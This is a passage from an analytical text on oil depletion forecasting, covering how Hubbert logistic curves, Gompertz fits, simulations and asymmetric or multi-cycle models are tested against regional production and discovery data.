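| E | No | 61% | 403% | No |
| F | Yes | 24% | 124% | Yes |
| G | No | 129% | 258% | No |
| H | Yes | 77% | 124% | No |
| I | No | No earlier line | 175% | Yes |
| J | Yes | 55% | 124% | No |

Only four of the ten regions passed. Region B's plot had three successive straight stretches, which implied totals (K) of 14, 67 and 559 percent of the region's production to 2007. The first two estimates were too low, since production had already exceeded them by 2007. The third may be no more reliable, because nothing in the plot distinguishes its line from the two that failed.

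Three of the five regions that had already peaked passed the test, compared with one of the five that had not. Counting four passes is a little generous, because Region F is included even though an early line implies 24 percent. It counts as consistent because its two later lines, at 112 and 124 percent, agree with each other.

Companies usually develop onshore fields long before offshore ones, so Region B's breaks might have come from mixing the two. Sorrell and Speirs separated them, and each part still had a break. The estimated offshore total jumped from 37 to 211 percent of offshore production, and the estimated onshore total jumped from 39 to 268 percent of onshore production. The latest offshore and onshore estimates add up to 262 percent of the region's production, less than half the 559 percent estimated from the combined record.

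In all six regions that failed, the latest line gave the highest total. New provinces and new technology can cause this, but the shape of the production curve can do it too. If production follows a Gompertz curve, then

P/Q = b ln(K/Q)

where b is a constant. Plotted against Q, this falls steeply at first and then flattens. A straight line that touches it at a given Q reaches zero at

Q × (1 + ln(K/Q))

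When 10 percent of K has been extracted, that line gives a total of only 33 percent of the true K. At the Gompertz peak, with 37 percent extracted, it gives 74 percent, and with 70 percent extracted it gives 95 percent. A forecaster would keep finding straight lines that fit reasonably well but give successively larger totals. Several of the ten regions had plots with this curved shape.

In 1977 the resource economist Harris ran a similar test on Hubbert's other method, which extrapolates the oil found per foot of exploratory drilling. According to Sorrell and Speirs, Harris applied Hubbert's procedure to the first 500 million feet of American drilling and then to longer records, up to 1.4 billion feet. The estimated total rose strongly as the record grew. Harris also fitted the curve by ordinary least squares instead of Hubbert's procedure and got a total of 134 Gb, less than companies had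 already discovered.

Fits to discoveries can err in either direction. For the same ten regions, Sorrell and Speirs fitted logistic curves to cumulative discoveries, shortening the record in steps from 2007 back to 1985. In six regions, the totals estimated from the shortest and full records differed by no more than 10 percent of the oil discovered. In the other four, the difference was 21 to 179 percent. Lengthening the record raised the estimated total in six regions and lowered it in three, while Region B's estimates first fell and then rose. With a Gompertz curve, Region E's estimated total fell by about twenty times the oil discovered there.

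This discovery test was easier than a real forecast. The 1985 record contained only fields found by 1985, but it used their sizes as estimated in 2007. A forecaster in 1985 would have had that year's estimates, which were mostly smaller because later revisions had not yet raised them. Sorrell and Speirs expect that those estimates would have given less consistent totals. A fair test therefore needs the data available on the cutoff date.

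Some methods do pass tests on withheld data. Barouch and Kaufman, whose work Sorrell and Speirs describe, built a model in which explorers draw fields from a fixed population and are more likely to draw the large ones first. They gave it the first 15 discoveries in the Leduc area of western Canada and used it to predict the sizes of the next 40. Companies had already made 28 of those discoveries, and the predictions for these were within 7 percent of the actual sizes overall, though some individual errors were large. But this model needs a size for every field and an area with uniform geology, and forecasters often turn to Hubbert's curve because they have only a national production total.

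### Swapping the curve

Moore's Gompertz curve matched American production about as well as Hubbert's logistic but gave almost twice the total. In 1966 John Ryan, an oil company economist, argued that this was unsurprising. Both curves always rise and have three adjustable constants, so either one should fit almost any series that never falls. Ryan concluded, in a passage quoted by Sorrell and Speirs, that a good fit "does not, therefore, provide a sound basis for long-term extrapolation". Many other formulas would fit the same history and give widely different totals. In 1981, for example, Wiorkowski found that two more flexible curves fit American production equally well but gave totals of 235 and 445 Gb.

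Sorrell and Speirs fitted a logistic and a Gompertz curve to cumulative discoveries in each of the ten regions. This table gives K as a percentage of the oil discovered by 2007.

| Region | R², logistic | R², Gompertz | K, logistic | K, Gompertz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.988 | 0.993 | 95% | 99% |
| B | 0.987 | 0.988 | 157% | 519% |
| C | 0.999 | 0.998 | 99% | 109% |
| D | 0.999 | 0.999 | 108% | 144% |
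| E | 0.999 | 0.996 | 111% | 156% |
| F | 0.970 | 0.968 | 135% | 236% |
| G | 0.999 | 0.996 | 104% | 127% |
| H | 0.990 | 0.992 | 97% | 100% |
| I | 0.971 | 0.981 | 97% | 98% |
| J | 0.988 | 0.993 | 93% | 96% |

On average, the logistic and Gompertz fits differed by 0.001 in R² and by 59 percent of discoveries to date in K. Both averages exaggerate the contrast between the small difference in R² and the large difference in K. The logistic fit better in some regions and the Gompertz in others, so positive and negative differences in R² partly cancel. The average absolute difference is about 0.003. Region B accounts for more than half of the 59 percent. Without it, the average difference in K is 25 percent, and the median for all ten regions is about 17 percent.

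The result holds after these corrections. In Region D the two curves have the same R² to three decimal places, but the Gompertz total is a third larger. A higher R² also does not mean that the curves agree better. Both fit Region D more closely than Region I, but in Region I their totals differ by only 1 percent of discoveries.

The Gompertz curve gave a higher total than the logistic in every region, so the choice of curve biases the estimate in a predictable direction. Forecasters can get the result they expect, either a large K from the Gompertz or an early peak from the logistic, without seeing anything wrong with the fit.

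The two curves can also agree and both be wrong. In the five regions where they agreed best (A, C, H, I and J), the logistic total was below the amount already discovered, and in three of them the Gompertz total was too. Discoveries in these regions had nearly stopped, so both curves leveled off close to the latest data. The ranges around the estimates did include possible values, but a forecaster who reported only the best fit would have published an impossible total.

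A comparison is more useful if the curves have substantially different shapes. A Gaussian and a logistic are both symmetric and give similar answers, so their agreement is little evidence that production will be symmetric. Bartlett fitted a Gaussian to American production and estimated a total, K, of 222 Gb, about three-quarters of which had been produced by 1995. Cumulative American production had passed that total by 2021.

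Changing the type of data is an even harsher test. Sorrell and Speirs also fitted curves to discoveries plotted against the number of exploratory wells, but this worked in only six of the ten regions. This method, linearization and the fit to discoveries over time all gave similar totals in only one of those six, Region I.

### A simulated oil industry

In tests on real regions, nobody knows the true K until production ends. Sterman, Richardson and Davidsen (1987), in *Modeling the Estimation of Petroleum Resources in the United States*, therefore simulated an oil industry and applied two estimation methods to the data it produced. The USGS had noted in 1975 that extrapolating a region's record and estimating its resources from similar regions often give widely different results. Because the true K was known in the simulation, each method's estimate could be compared with it.

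The simulated industry starts in 1870 with 550 Gb of oil in the ground in the United States outside Alaska. Companies explore and drill when they expect a profit. Part of their revenue pays for research, which gradually raises the share of the oil that explorers can find and the share that wells can recover. But each discovery leaves less to find, so in time drilling yields less per foot and the price rises. After delays of several years, consumers use less oil or switch to imports and synthetic fuel. The modelers supplied economic growth and import prices as inputs.

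Simulated production is roughly bell-shaped, although no equation in the model imposes a logistic curve. It declines more slowly than it rises and peaks in 1968, two years before the actual peak. Technology could have made at most half of the oil, or 275 Gb, recoverable. Producers had extracted only about 228 Gb by 2050, because substitutes became cheaper than the remaining oil. The true K in the simulation is therefore 228 Gb.

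Sterman and colleagues turned Hubbert's method into a fixed procedure. They fitted logistic curves to cumulative production plus recoverable reserves from 1900 onward, trying many values of K and keeping the one that gave the highest R². They repeated this with data ending in 1935, 1940, 1945 and so on.

Before 1940 the best fit had an infinite K, so it gave no finite estimate of the total. By 1945 the estimate had fallen below the true total. It was 165 Gb in 1955 and 170 Gb in 1970, and it came within 10 percent of the true total only by 1990 and within 5 percent by 2005.

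The 99 percent interval for 1955 ran from 152 to 181 Gb, but the true total was 228 Gb, 47 Gb above the upper end. Such an interval should miss once in a hundred times. Sterman and colleagues added no measurement error to the data, so bad records can't explain the miss. The logistic was the wrong curve for this industry, and the interval did not account for that. They also found that every K from 150 to 200 Gb gave the same R² to three decimal places. This range happens to match the one Hubbert gave in 1956, and it also excludes 228 Gb.

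They give two reasons for the low estimates. The Great Depression slowed the growth of discoveries, which has the same effect on a logistic fit as depletion. The logistic also has a fixed total, but in the simulation the recoverable share of the oil kept rising, from about 30 percent in 1960 to 46 percent in 2020.

The infinite estimates before 1940 had the opposite cause. Better technology was adding to reserves faster than production depleted them, and the falling real price of oil made demand grow faster than the economy. Depletion began with the first barrel, but these two effects kept it from showing in the national totals.

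The rival method, modeled on the practice of the USGS, did worse. It estimated the oil in unexplored areas from past drilling yields and added an allowance for better recovery. Its estimate passed 500 Gb in 1959, more than 220 percent of the true total. By 1960 the method assumed that each foot drilled would find four times as much oil as it really did, and that producers would eventually recover 55 percent of the oil in place. The estimate fell to 324 Gb by 1980 and 290 Gb by 2000.

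This second result is less independent than the first. The overshoot depends largely on how slowly the simulated geologists notice that yields are falling. Sterman and colleagues set that delay at 15 years, based partly on how long the USGS had relied on Zapp's assumption of a constant yield. So the simulation explains how estimates like Zapp's 590 Gb could have arisen, but it doesn't show that every geological estimate will overshoot.

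Sterman and colleagues concluded that the accuracy of Hubbert's method "was no fluke". This is fair as a comparison of the two methods around 1960, when Hubbert's estimate was more than a quarter too low and the other was more than twice the true value. It is harder to accept as an assessment of Hubbert's estimate of K, which stayed more than 10 percent too low for decades while its interval implied much greater precision.

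A low K can even improve the predicted date. With the American figures for 1956, the formula from earlier puts the peak in 1967 for a K of 165 Gb and in 1976 for 228 Gb. The simulated peak came in 1968, closer to the date from the lower, incorrect total. Production peaked before the halfway point, so the error from assuming a peak at halfway largely canceled the error from the low K. Forecasters should therefore score the total and the date separately, because getting one right is not evidence that the other is right.

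The test also uses only one simulated history, adjusted to resemble the United States. Sterman and colleagues point out that events could have gone differently: discoveries could have come earlier, or recovery could have improved at a different pace. They left the effect of noisy data to later research. Running the procedure on hundreds of simulated histories would show how often it fails.

### Has a third of the total been produced?

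Hubbert's one-third rule for linearization is hard to apply because, as Pesaran and Samiei objected, checking it requires knowing K. Estimating K from the fit doesn't remove the problem, because a fit that sets K too low also makes the region look more mature than it is.

When Region B had produced 7 percent of its 2007 total, the first straight line would have implied that the region had already produced half of K, well past Hubbert's threshold. If the latest line is right, the region had produced just over 1 percent of K.

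The same difficulty affects the world total. The 1,128 Gb produced by the end of 2007 is more than a third of K only if K is below 3,384 Gb, which is true of only some published estimates.

Passing the threshold doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate either. American producers had extracted 106 Gb by the end of 1974, or 46 percent of the simulation's 228 Gb total. Simulated production closely followed the real record, but the logistic estimate was more than 10 percent too low then and for years afterward.

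The rule can still serve as a warning if the forecaster takes K from outside the fit. The safest choice is the highest total that geologists consider plausible. If cumulative production is less than a third of that total, the production record probably can't determine K, however straight the line looks.

### A testing procedure

A forecaster can combine these tests into one routine and run it before publishing a date.

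1. Write down the fitting rules in advance, including which early years to drop and how to calculate the interval.
2. Choose a series of past forecast dates, for example every five years, and for each one use only the figures available at the time.
3. At each date, fit at least two curves with different shapes, such as a logistic and a Gompertz.
4. Record the forecast of yearly production 5, 10 and 20 years ahead, the predicted peak date, K, and an interval for each.
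5. Make the same production forecasts with a simple trend, such as no change from the latest year or the average growth of the past decade.
6. Compare all the forecasts with what happened, and count how often the intervals contained the outcome.
7. Repeat the whole routine on simulated histories with a known K, including some with recessions, quotas and new technology.

The longer forecasts matter because fits with different totals can predict similar production for years. In the invented region, the fits with a K of 146, 200 and 371 Gb all start from 60 Gb extracted. They predict production of 2.4, 2.8 and 3.2 Gb a year after five years, and a noisy year or two could hide much of the difference. After 15 years, the predictions are 2.2, 3.0 and 4.2 Gb a year.

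Comparing the bell curve with a simple trend shows whether the curve adds anything. Sorrell and Speirs fitted a logistic to yearly world production up to 2007, which they considered implausible. It gives about 22 Gb for 2016, while assuming no change from 2007 gives 31 Gb. BP put actual production at about 92.2 million barrels a day, or roughly 34 Gb for the year, so the logistic missed by about 12 Gb and the level line by about 3 Gb. If a fitted curve is less accurate than a level line over ten years, there is little reason to trust its peak date, even though a level line can't predict a peak and will fail over several decades in a finite region.

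Checking K takes longer, but some estimates can be ruled out early. An estimate of K is wrong if cumulative production later exceeds it, and so is a predicted peak if the production rate later exceeds it. An estimate that passes both checks may still be wrong.

Checking how often intervals contain the outcome requires a reasonable number of forecasts. If 90 percent intervals are well calibrated, about nine in ten should contain the outcome. Eight out of ten would be unremarkable, since well-calibrated intervals score eight or fewer about a quarter of the time. Six or fewer would happen in only about one in 80 sets of ten forecasts, so it would be good evidence that the intervals are too narrow. These odds assume independent forecasts, but forecasts for one country made in 1990, 1995 and 2000 share most of their data and are affected by the same shocks. Ten forecasts from ten different regions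 provide much stronger evidence, although a worldwide recession can still affect all of them at once.

Forecasters will naturally use the results to pick the curve that did best. Its score then overstates how well it predicts, because with enough curves, one will do well by luck. They should set aside a few regions, or the last ten years of data, and use them only once, to test the chosen curve.

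## Judging whether the model's assumptions hold

Tests on past data can show where a curve worked but not why, and a forecaster needs to know why before using it in a new region. Some of the model's assumptions come from physics and hold in any oil region. Others only describe the shape of past production in places such as the United States and can fail elsewhere.

### What comes from physics

The stock of oil is finite, so production can't grow forever. Production from individual fields also declines, because their pressure falls and water breaks through into the wells. *Global Oil Depletion* (2009), a review by the UK Energy Research Centre, adds that a few large fields usually hold most of a region's oil, and that companies tend to find these fields early because the fields cover more ground. About 70,000 fields were producing in 2007, but 110 of them supplied half of the world's oil,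 and Ghawar in Saudi Arabia alone supplied 7 percent.

These facts can produce a peak without a logistic equation. Suppose companies open one field a year, each 10 percent smaller than the last, and every year extract a tenth of the oil left in each open field. Production rises while the new fields add more than the old ones lose. It peaks after nine or ten years, when 26 to 30 percent of all the oil has been extracted. In a similar model that UKERC describes, with a triangular production curve for each field, the peak comes when about one third has been extracted. In the first example, the reserves-to-production ratio for the open fields is ten years both before and after the peak, so it can't be used to predict the peak.

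The order in which companies open fields greatly affects how much of the oil is gone by the peak. If they opened fifty such fields from smallest to largest, production would rise until the last one opened, with 52 percent of the oil extracted. With fifty fields of equal size, the peak would also come in the fiftieth year, but with 82 percent extracted. Physics guarantees a peak in all three cases, but it doesn't determine how much oil will be gone by then. Companies also only tend to open the largest fields first, and a government can reverse that order by keeping its best areas closed.

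### What the logistic equation adds

To get a date, the logistic model needs further assumptions that describe past curves.

| Assumption | Basis | Effect on the peak date |
|---|---|---|
| The stock is finite | Physics | Production must peak at some time |
| Flow from each field falls | Physics | Production grows only while new wells add more than old ones lose |
| Large fields come first | Common pattern | Tends to bring the peak forward |
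| Growth is proportional to Q | Description | Sets how fast production climbs toward the peak |
| P/Q falls in a straight line as Q rises | Description | Puts the peak at half of K |
| The decline mirrors the rise | Description | Leaves half of K for after the peak |
| There is only one cycle | Description | Makes the first peak the final one |

The growth assumption matters most in regions that are early in their production. By 1956 the world had produced about 88 Gb of the 1,250 Gb total that Hubbert assumed. At a constant 5 Gb a year, it would have reached the halfway point in 2063, but the logistic formula gives 1998. For the United States, with a K of 150 Gb, the two dates differ by only about seven months, because little oil remained to be extracted before the halfway point.

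The assumption that P/Q falls in a straight line matters more in mature regions. A Gompertz curve peaks at 37 percent of K, and the United States had already produced 35 percent. With the same K, cumulative production and current production, a Gompertz curve would therefore have put the American peak in early 1957 instead of late 1964. Hubbert's peak moved less, from about 1965 to about 1970, when he added 50 Gb to the total.

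The curve's symmetry follows from the growth assumption and the straight line together, so it is not a separate input to the equation. The single-cycle assumption doesn't affect the calculated date, but that date marks the final maximum only if the assumption holds. Deming notes that United States production passed its 1970 peak in 2018, so that peak was not the final maximum.

### Past production as a measure of knowledge

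One justification for the growth assumption is that Q, the cumulative production, measures the industry's size and knowledge. This is plausible for a large region whose industry grew gradually. But Q can never fall, even when the industry shrinks. US oil demand dropped by 22 percent between 1929 and 1932, while cumulative production kept rising.

Production can also jump when large projects start up. Laherrère explains in Oil & Gas Journal that the trans-Alaskan pipeline needed a minimum flow to operate, so production could not build up gradually. In the British North Sea, companies brought several giant fields into production almost together, about ten years after the first discoveries. Both regions had little production history before the jump.

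Knowledge can also come from outside the production record, as it did with the seismograph in Illinois. Nothing in the state's record had pointed to a new boom. Brandt (2009), in *Methods of forecasting future oil supply*, remarks that an observer in 1915 could understandably have thought the industry there was finished.

### Adding up many fields

Another justification is statistical. According to the central limit theorem, sums of many independent random quantities tend toward a bell-shaped distribution. For example, a single die is equally likely to show any number from 1 to 6, but the sum of five dice is far more likely to be 17 or 18 than 5 or 30. Laherrère used this theorem to argue that many lopsided field curves should add up to a symmetric one.

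Brandt objects that oil fields aren't independent. Their owners face the same oil price, wars and recessions, and often the same regulators and refineries. Suppose there are 100 equal fields, and random events move each field's output by about 20 percent. If the fields are independent, total output moves by only about 2 percent. But a recession that cuts every field's output by 10 percent cuts the total by 10 percent, however many fields there are.

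Even if fields were independent, their combined production would not necessarily follow a bell curve. The central limit theorem applies to sums of random quantities, such as dice scores, but a region's production is a sum of curves over time, and its shape depends on when the fields start. If ten thousand independent fields each produce for twenty years and their starting dates are spread evenly over a century, total production stays nearly level for eighty years. Adding up fields smooths out small irregularities, but the total forms a bell only if the development of new fields speeds up and then slows down.

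### Models of the search for oil

A more promising justification starts with exploration. Rehrl and Friedrich, whose 2006 argument Brandt sets out, derived a logistic curve for discoveries as follows.

1. Geological knowledge is proportional to cumulative discoveries, D.
2. The rate of discovery is proportional to knowledge, and therefore to D. On its own, this makes discoveries grow exponentially.
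3. Each discovery leaves less oil to find, so the rate is also proportional to K − D.
4. Combining the two effects gives a rate of discovery of aD(K − D), where a is a constant. This is the logistic equation with D in place of Q.

The derivation explains both the growth and the slowdown, but not the exact shape of the curve. Rehrl and Friedrich admit they had no justification for making the relationships directly proportional. If knowledge grew with the square root of discoveries instead, the rate of discovery would peak when companies had found a third of the oil, rather than half.

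A logistic discovery curve implies a logistic production curve only if production follows discovery after a constant delay. Laherrère matched the two curves by shifting discoveries by 33 years for the lower 48 American states, 17 for the former Soviet Union and 11 for Britain, so the delay in one region is a poor guide to the delay in another.

Producers can also hold back oil they have already found. Mercure and Salas (2012), in *On the global economic potentials and marginal costs of non-renewable resources*, point out that OPEC's reserves equal about 80 years of its production, far more than elsewhere. They also describe how activity in Canada's tar sands, which companies already knew about, surged in 2007, when oil passed a threshold of roughly $85 to $95 a barrel. It stopped in 2008 when the price fell back, and resumed in 2009.

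Reynolds simulated the search for oil by imagining shipwrecked islanders looking for tins of food buried in the sand, with each find making the next less likely. Bardi extended the idea by letting successful searchers multiply. Brandt reports that the simplest version gave a roughly symmetric bell curve with a slightly steeper decline, while in more elaborate versions production fell much faster than it had risen. This is another problem, because production in real oil regions usually falls more slowly than it rose.

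Economic models can also produce rounded peaks, for example if demand grows for a time or technology lowers costs before depletion raises them. Brandt finds it hopeful that such different models produce the same general shape, but this also means that a bell-shaped production record can't show which mechanism produced it. UKERC concludes that no robust theory favors the logistic over other curves.

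### Brandt's comparison of 139 regions

Without a convincing theory, the best support for the bell curve would be many regions whose production followed one. In 2007 Brandt compared the production histories of 139 regions, from American states to groups of countries. He fitted symmetric and asymmetric versions of three shapes to each history: a Gaussian bell, a triangle, and a curve with exponential growth and decline that meet at a sharp point. He ranked the fits with Akaike's information criterion, which penalized the asymmetric versions for their extra parameter.

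Among the symmetric curves, the Gaussian fit best in 59 regions, only 42 percent of the sample, and the triangle and the exponential curve in 26 each. When Brandt allowed asymmetry, the asymmetric exponential curve fit best in 25 regions and the asymmetric Gaussian in 14. Sixteen regions departed significantly from all six curves.

These results support a general rise and fall much better than they support a particular formula. Michael Lynch was more critical in Oil & Gas Journal's *Petroleum resources pessimism debunked in Hubbert model and Hubbert modelers' assessment*, finding that only 8 of 51 countries outside OPEC appeared to follow a bell curve. The two counts are compatible because a bell curve can fit a country's production better than a triangle does and still fit it badly.

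Brandt's sample also has limits. He defined regions by political borders because he lacked data for geological ones. Some regions contain others, so the 139 histories are not independent. Where production was still growing, the fit tested only the rising side of the curve.

The evidence against symmetry is stronger. Brandt compared growth and decline in 74 regions that were past their peak, and 67 of them had grown faster than they declined. The median rates, as UKERC reports them, were 7.8 percent a year for growth and 2.6 percent for decline. At those rates, production doubles in about 9 years on the way up and takes about 27 years to halve on the way down. Large regions declined more slowly than small ones. The average decline was 4.1 percent a year, but 1.9 percent when weighted by production.

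Some of this asymmetry may come from when the regions were observed. A logistic curve falls slowly just after its peak and faster later. If r is 7.8 percent, a symmetric curve grows by an average of 5.8 percent a year over the 70 years before its peak and falls by 2.8 percent a year over the next 20. A region that peaked recently can therefore look asymmetric even if its decline will eventually mirror its rise. Regions that peaked many decades ago provide a fairer test.

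There are also good reasons to expect a slow decline. Better recovery methods keep old fields producing, and companies usually extract the difficult oil later and more slowly than the easy oil.

If production grew at 7.8 percent up to a sharp peak and then fell at 2.6 percent, only a quarter of the total would come before the peak. Using USGS estimates of the remaining oil, UKERC calculated that 55 countries had also produced an average of 25 percent of their totals when decline began. But the consulting firm PFC Energy had found 54 percent for 18 countries, according to Brandt. The different samples and estimates of K probably explain most of the gap, and the 54 percent will fall if estimates of K keep rising.

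A forecaster shouldn't simply replace the halfway rule with a 25 percent rule. By the end of 2007 the world had produced about 38 percent of a 3,000 Gb total, and production continued to rise. When one country's production declines, other countries can increase theirs, so world production can peak at a later stage of depletion than a typical country's does.

### Why the United States suited the model

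American production before 1970 came from thousands of fields in many basins, and Laherrère describes exploration in the lower 48 states as one continuous cycle. Forecasters also had unusually good public data, because state regulators needed accurate figures to match production to demand.

Regulation also kept prices stable. The Texas Railroad Commission, which regulated oil in the largest producing state, and similar bodies elsewhere limited how much each well could produce. Between 1957 and 1968, the Texas limits kept more than half of the state's capacity idle. This held prices well above costs and let production follow the steady growth of demand.

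Cavallo, in Oil & Gas Journal, lists the conditions that Hubbert's model needs: prices that suit both consumers and producers, stable political and market rules, exponentially growing consumption, available imports, and a reasonable estimate of the easily accessible oil. Imports matter because they meet the demand that domestic production can't. Without them, a shortage would have raised prices sharply and cut demand, and production would have peaked earlier and more abruptly.

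Too many imports would also have made the forecast wrong. In the late 1950s, companies could deliver foreign oil to the East Coast for 60 to 70 percent less than the price of American crude. In 1958 US demand rose by 300,000 barrels a day, but domestic production fell by 460,000 and imports filled the gap. The Eisenhower administration imposed mandatory import limits in March 1959, and American production began to grow again. Cavallo argues in Oil & Gas Journal that without those limits, production would in effect have peaked in 1957.

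The production limits may also have moved the peak. In 1962, production and idle capacity together came to 10.7 million barrels a day, more than the 9.4 million the country produced at the 1970 peak. Pipelines could not have carried all of that oil, since Hubbert's figure for idle capacity ignored transport. Even so, without the limits production might have peaked in the 1960s.

In *Oil Production in the Lower 48 States*, Kaufmann and Cleveland (2001) tested statistically how real oil prices, average production costs and Texas's limits on production influenced output. Their model, which looks for long-term movements that these series share with production, accounted for most of the variation in production between 1938 and 1991. They concluded that the accuracy of Hubbert's curve was "fortuitous".

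Brandt doubts that the model can separate the effects of economics from those of depletion. Average production costs rose sharply shortly before 1970, and rising costs may be how depletion ends growth. Companies use up the cheap oil, the next barrels cost more, and production falls. Later events support this reading. Cleveland and Kaufmann (1991), in *Forecasting Ultimate Oil Recovery and Its Rate of Production*, describe a period in which production in the lower 48 states fell by 20 percent while real oil prices tripled. If low prices had caused the decline, the price increase should have reversed it.

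Depletion explains well why production kept falling after 1970, but it can't explain import quotas or the Texas limits. Policy and demand had a large part in making 1970 the peak year.

Even the symmetry of the American curve was partly an accident. Laherrère noticed matching shoulders on either side of the peak, one in the late 1950s, caused by production limits, and one in the early 1980s, caused by high prices. By 2011, when Resilience published *The US crude production peak is not symmetrical*, the slow decline had made the curve clearly lopsided.

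### Peaks without depletion

A logistic fit treats any slowdown as depletion, even if a quota caused it. Suppose a region with practically unlimited oil has produced 20 Gb when a quota fixes its production at 1 Gb a year for twenty years. Cumulative production doubles to 40 Gb, so P/Q falls from 0.05 to 0.025. A straight line through those two points, plotted against cumulative production, reaches zero at 60 Gb. Hubbert linearization would therefore give a K of 60 Gb and a peak halfway through the quota period, though depletion had no effect on production.

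The United States could have given a similar false signal. If cheap imports had caused a lasting peak in 1957, a forecaster who assumed that half the oil had been produced would have estimated K at about 113 Gb. The country had produced more than twice that by 2021.

A fall in demand has the same effect. After the Iranian revolution of 1979, oil prices rose to about $50 a barrel in 1996 dollars. US demand fell by about 20 percent between 1978 and 1983, and world demand by about 16 percent. Falling demand also reduced Pennsylvania's anthracite production.

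Political collapse and war can also cut production. Iraq's production has been so irregular that even the best-fitting Gaussian describes it poorly. Production in the former Soviet Union looked more regular, with a peak in 1985. Laherrère treated that peak as the halfway point, which suggested a K of about 180 Gb, although reported discoveries came to 290 Gb. He had other evidence that the reported figures were too high, and he expected the decline to continue after the disruption of the early 1990s. But according to Cavallo, Russian production grew by about 800,000 barrels a day in 2003 and 740,000 in 2004.

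A forecaster needs more than the production curve to find the cause of a peak. Depletion is more likely if production falls while prices are high, little capacity is idle and companies are free to drill. Growing idle capacity suggests weak demand or a quota.

Prices alone can mislead, especially if a government controls them. In the 1960s federal regulators held the price of natural gas sold between American states to less than a third of the price of oil with the same energy content. Gas production peaked in the early 1970s, close to the 1976 peak in Hubbert's model. Regulators then let the price rise nearly sixfold between 1973 and 1983, which made new resources worth developing. By 2005 production was about twice what the model had predicted.

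Oil & Gas Journal's *Demand, supply will determine when world oil output peaks* argues that past production can't predict a peak because output depends on both supply and demand. This conclusion is too strong for a mature region that is already producing as fast as it can, but it is a fair warning wherever producers could easily extract more.

### Checks before fitting a curve

In World Oil's *Supply and Demand*, Robert Hirsch lists influences on a peak, including geology, new technology, damage to large fields, contract terms and political stability, but doubts that a scenario analysis with all of them would be worth its complexity. A shorter list can still show whether a Hubbert curve is a reasonable starting point. The table applies such a list to the United States around 1960 and, for each check, gives a case that fails it.

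| Check | What to look up | United States around 1960 | A case that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number and size of fields | Share of production from the ten largest fields | Thousands of fields in many basins | Alaska, with eight large fields |
| Maturity | Q as a share of the highest plausible K, and the trend in discoveries | Large discoveries were becoming rare, but estimates of K ran up to 590 Gb | The world in 1956, with about 7% extracted |
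| Freedom to explore | Closed areas, taxes, licensing and war | Mostly open | Iraq |
| Price stability | Real prices and price controls | Stable, with state support | US natural gas in the 1970s |
| Prospect of a new technique | Known oil that current methods can't extract at a profit | Deep water and shale, both decades away | Illinois before the seismograph |
| What sets the rate | Idle capacity, quotas and imports | Demand and state limits | Persian Gulf producers |

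A few fields can dominate production even when there are many, so the share of production from the largest fields is a better guide to whether the model's assumptions hold than the number of fields. If only a handful of fields are important, it makes more sense to forecast each one and add up the results.

Even the United States failed the last check, since a third of its capacity was idle. The forecast still held because demand grew fast enough to use up the spare capacity within a decade, and because import limits kept that demand from going to foreign producers. When demand grows slowly, idle capacity can last much longer. World consumption grew by only about 1.2 percent a year between 1990 and 2002, and Cavallo thought such slow growth could lead to a plateau lasting decades instead of a clear peak.

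Laherrère advises against using a Hubbert curve at all for the Persian Gulf countries, which have often held back production to support the price. Their past production mostly shows how much oil they chose to sell.

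## Replacing the single symmetric curve

A forecaster who finds that one of the logistic model's assumptions fails can drop that assumption and keep the others. The new model nearly always fits past production better because it has more adjustable parameters. To find out whether it also forecasts better, the forecaster has to test it on years left out of the fit.

| Model | Assumption it drops | Numbers to estimate | Data needed beyond yearly production |
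|---|---|---|---|
| Single logistic | None | 3 | None |
| Asymmetric curve | The decline mirrors the rise | 3 to 5 | None |
| Sum of logistic curves | There is only one cycle | 3 for each cycle | Ideally, a separate record for each resource |
| Growing reserves | The recoverable stock is fixed from the start | 5 | Yearly reserves |
| Resource and capital | Growth depends on past production | 5 | Capital used by the industry |
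| Prices and policy | Economic conditions don't matter | At least 1 more for each condition | Prices and quotas, past and future |
| Field by field | Total production follows a set curve | 3 for each declining field, plus those for discoveries | Production of every field |

### Letting the decline differ from the rise

The generalized logistic, which F. J. Richards proposed in 1959, adds one number, n, to the usual three:

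P = (r/n) × Q × (1 − (Q/K)ⁿ)

*Introduction to population dynamics and resource exploitation* (Canuto and Mazza, 2019) shows that production then peaks when the extracted share of K reaches (1/(n + 1))^(1/n). When n is 1, the curve is Hubbert's and the share is one half. Smaller values of n give a fast rise and a slow decline, and as n approaches zero the curve approaches a Gompertz curve, which peaks at 37 percent. Larger values give a slow rise and a fast decline.

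For the United States in 1956, with K at 150 Gb, the ordinary logistic puts the peak in late 1964. With the same K and production figures, the peak falls in 1961 if n is 0.5 and in 1968 if n is 2. Data from before the peak are hardly enough to distinguish these curves, since it is already difficult to estimate K and τ separately from such data.

Other formulas give each side of the peak its own width or rate. The asymmetric Gaussian that Brandt fitted to 139 regions has five parameters: the height and date of the peak, a width for each side, and how quickly the curve changes from one width to the other. The asymmetric exponential has four because it switches from growth to decline instantly.

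Hammond and Mackay's 1993 curve for British oil and gas needs only three:

P = A × t^c × e^(−at)

Here t is the number of years since production began, and the peak comes at t = c/a. If c is 2, about 32 percent of the total has been produced by then, so the curve has the long decline that most regions show. Yet Brandt reports that the curve's projections of the British oil peak were too pessimistic, despite its more realistic shape.

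The decline rate also depends on the size of the region. Brandt illustrates this with Wood and colleagues' rule that production declines once only ten years' worth of oil remains. The rule gives a sharp peak and a steep fall when applied to the world as a whole, but a rounded world peak when applied separately to ten regions that peak at different times. A forecaster should therefore take the decline rate from regions of similar size, not from single fields.

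Asymmetric curves need no extra data, so they are worth trying on any region well past its peak, where the steepness of the decline can be measured. Before the peak, they are most useful for showing how far the predicted peak date moves when n changes.

### Adding a curve for each cycle

Multi-cycle models add up several bells:

P(t) = P₁(t) + P₂(t) + …

Each bell curve has its own K, τ and peak date, so two cycles need six numbers and four need twelve. The idea of using more than one cycle goes back to Hubbert's 1956 account of Illinois, where the seismograph started a second cycle of exploration.

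Laherrère later argued that at most four cycles could describe production in almost every country, with each production peak following a peak in discoveries. Brandt notes that Laherrère showed only two examples. Still, the link to discoveries could make the method useful for forecasting, because a new wave of discoveries gives forecasters a reason to add a curve before the cycle appears in production data. Without discovery data, they have to add cycles based on bumps in past production.

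Canuto and Mazza modelled US crude oil production from 1860 to 2018 with two bell curves. They fitted a logistic bell to the data up to about 2005, subtracted it, and fitted a second bell to what remained from about 2000 onward.

| | First bell | Second bell |
|---|---|---|
| K | 230 Gb | 46 Gb |
| r | 5.7% a year | 28.5% a year |
| Peak date | early 1976 | mid-2020 |
| Peak rate | 9.0 million barrels a day | 8.9 million barrels a day |

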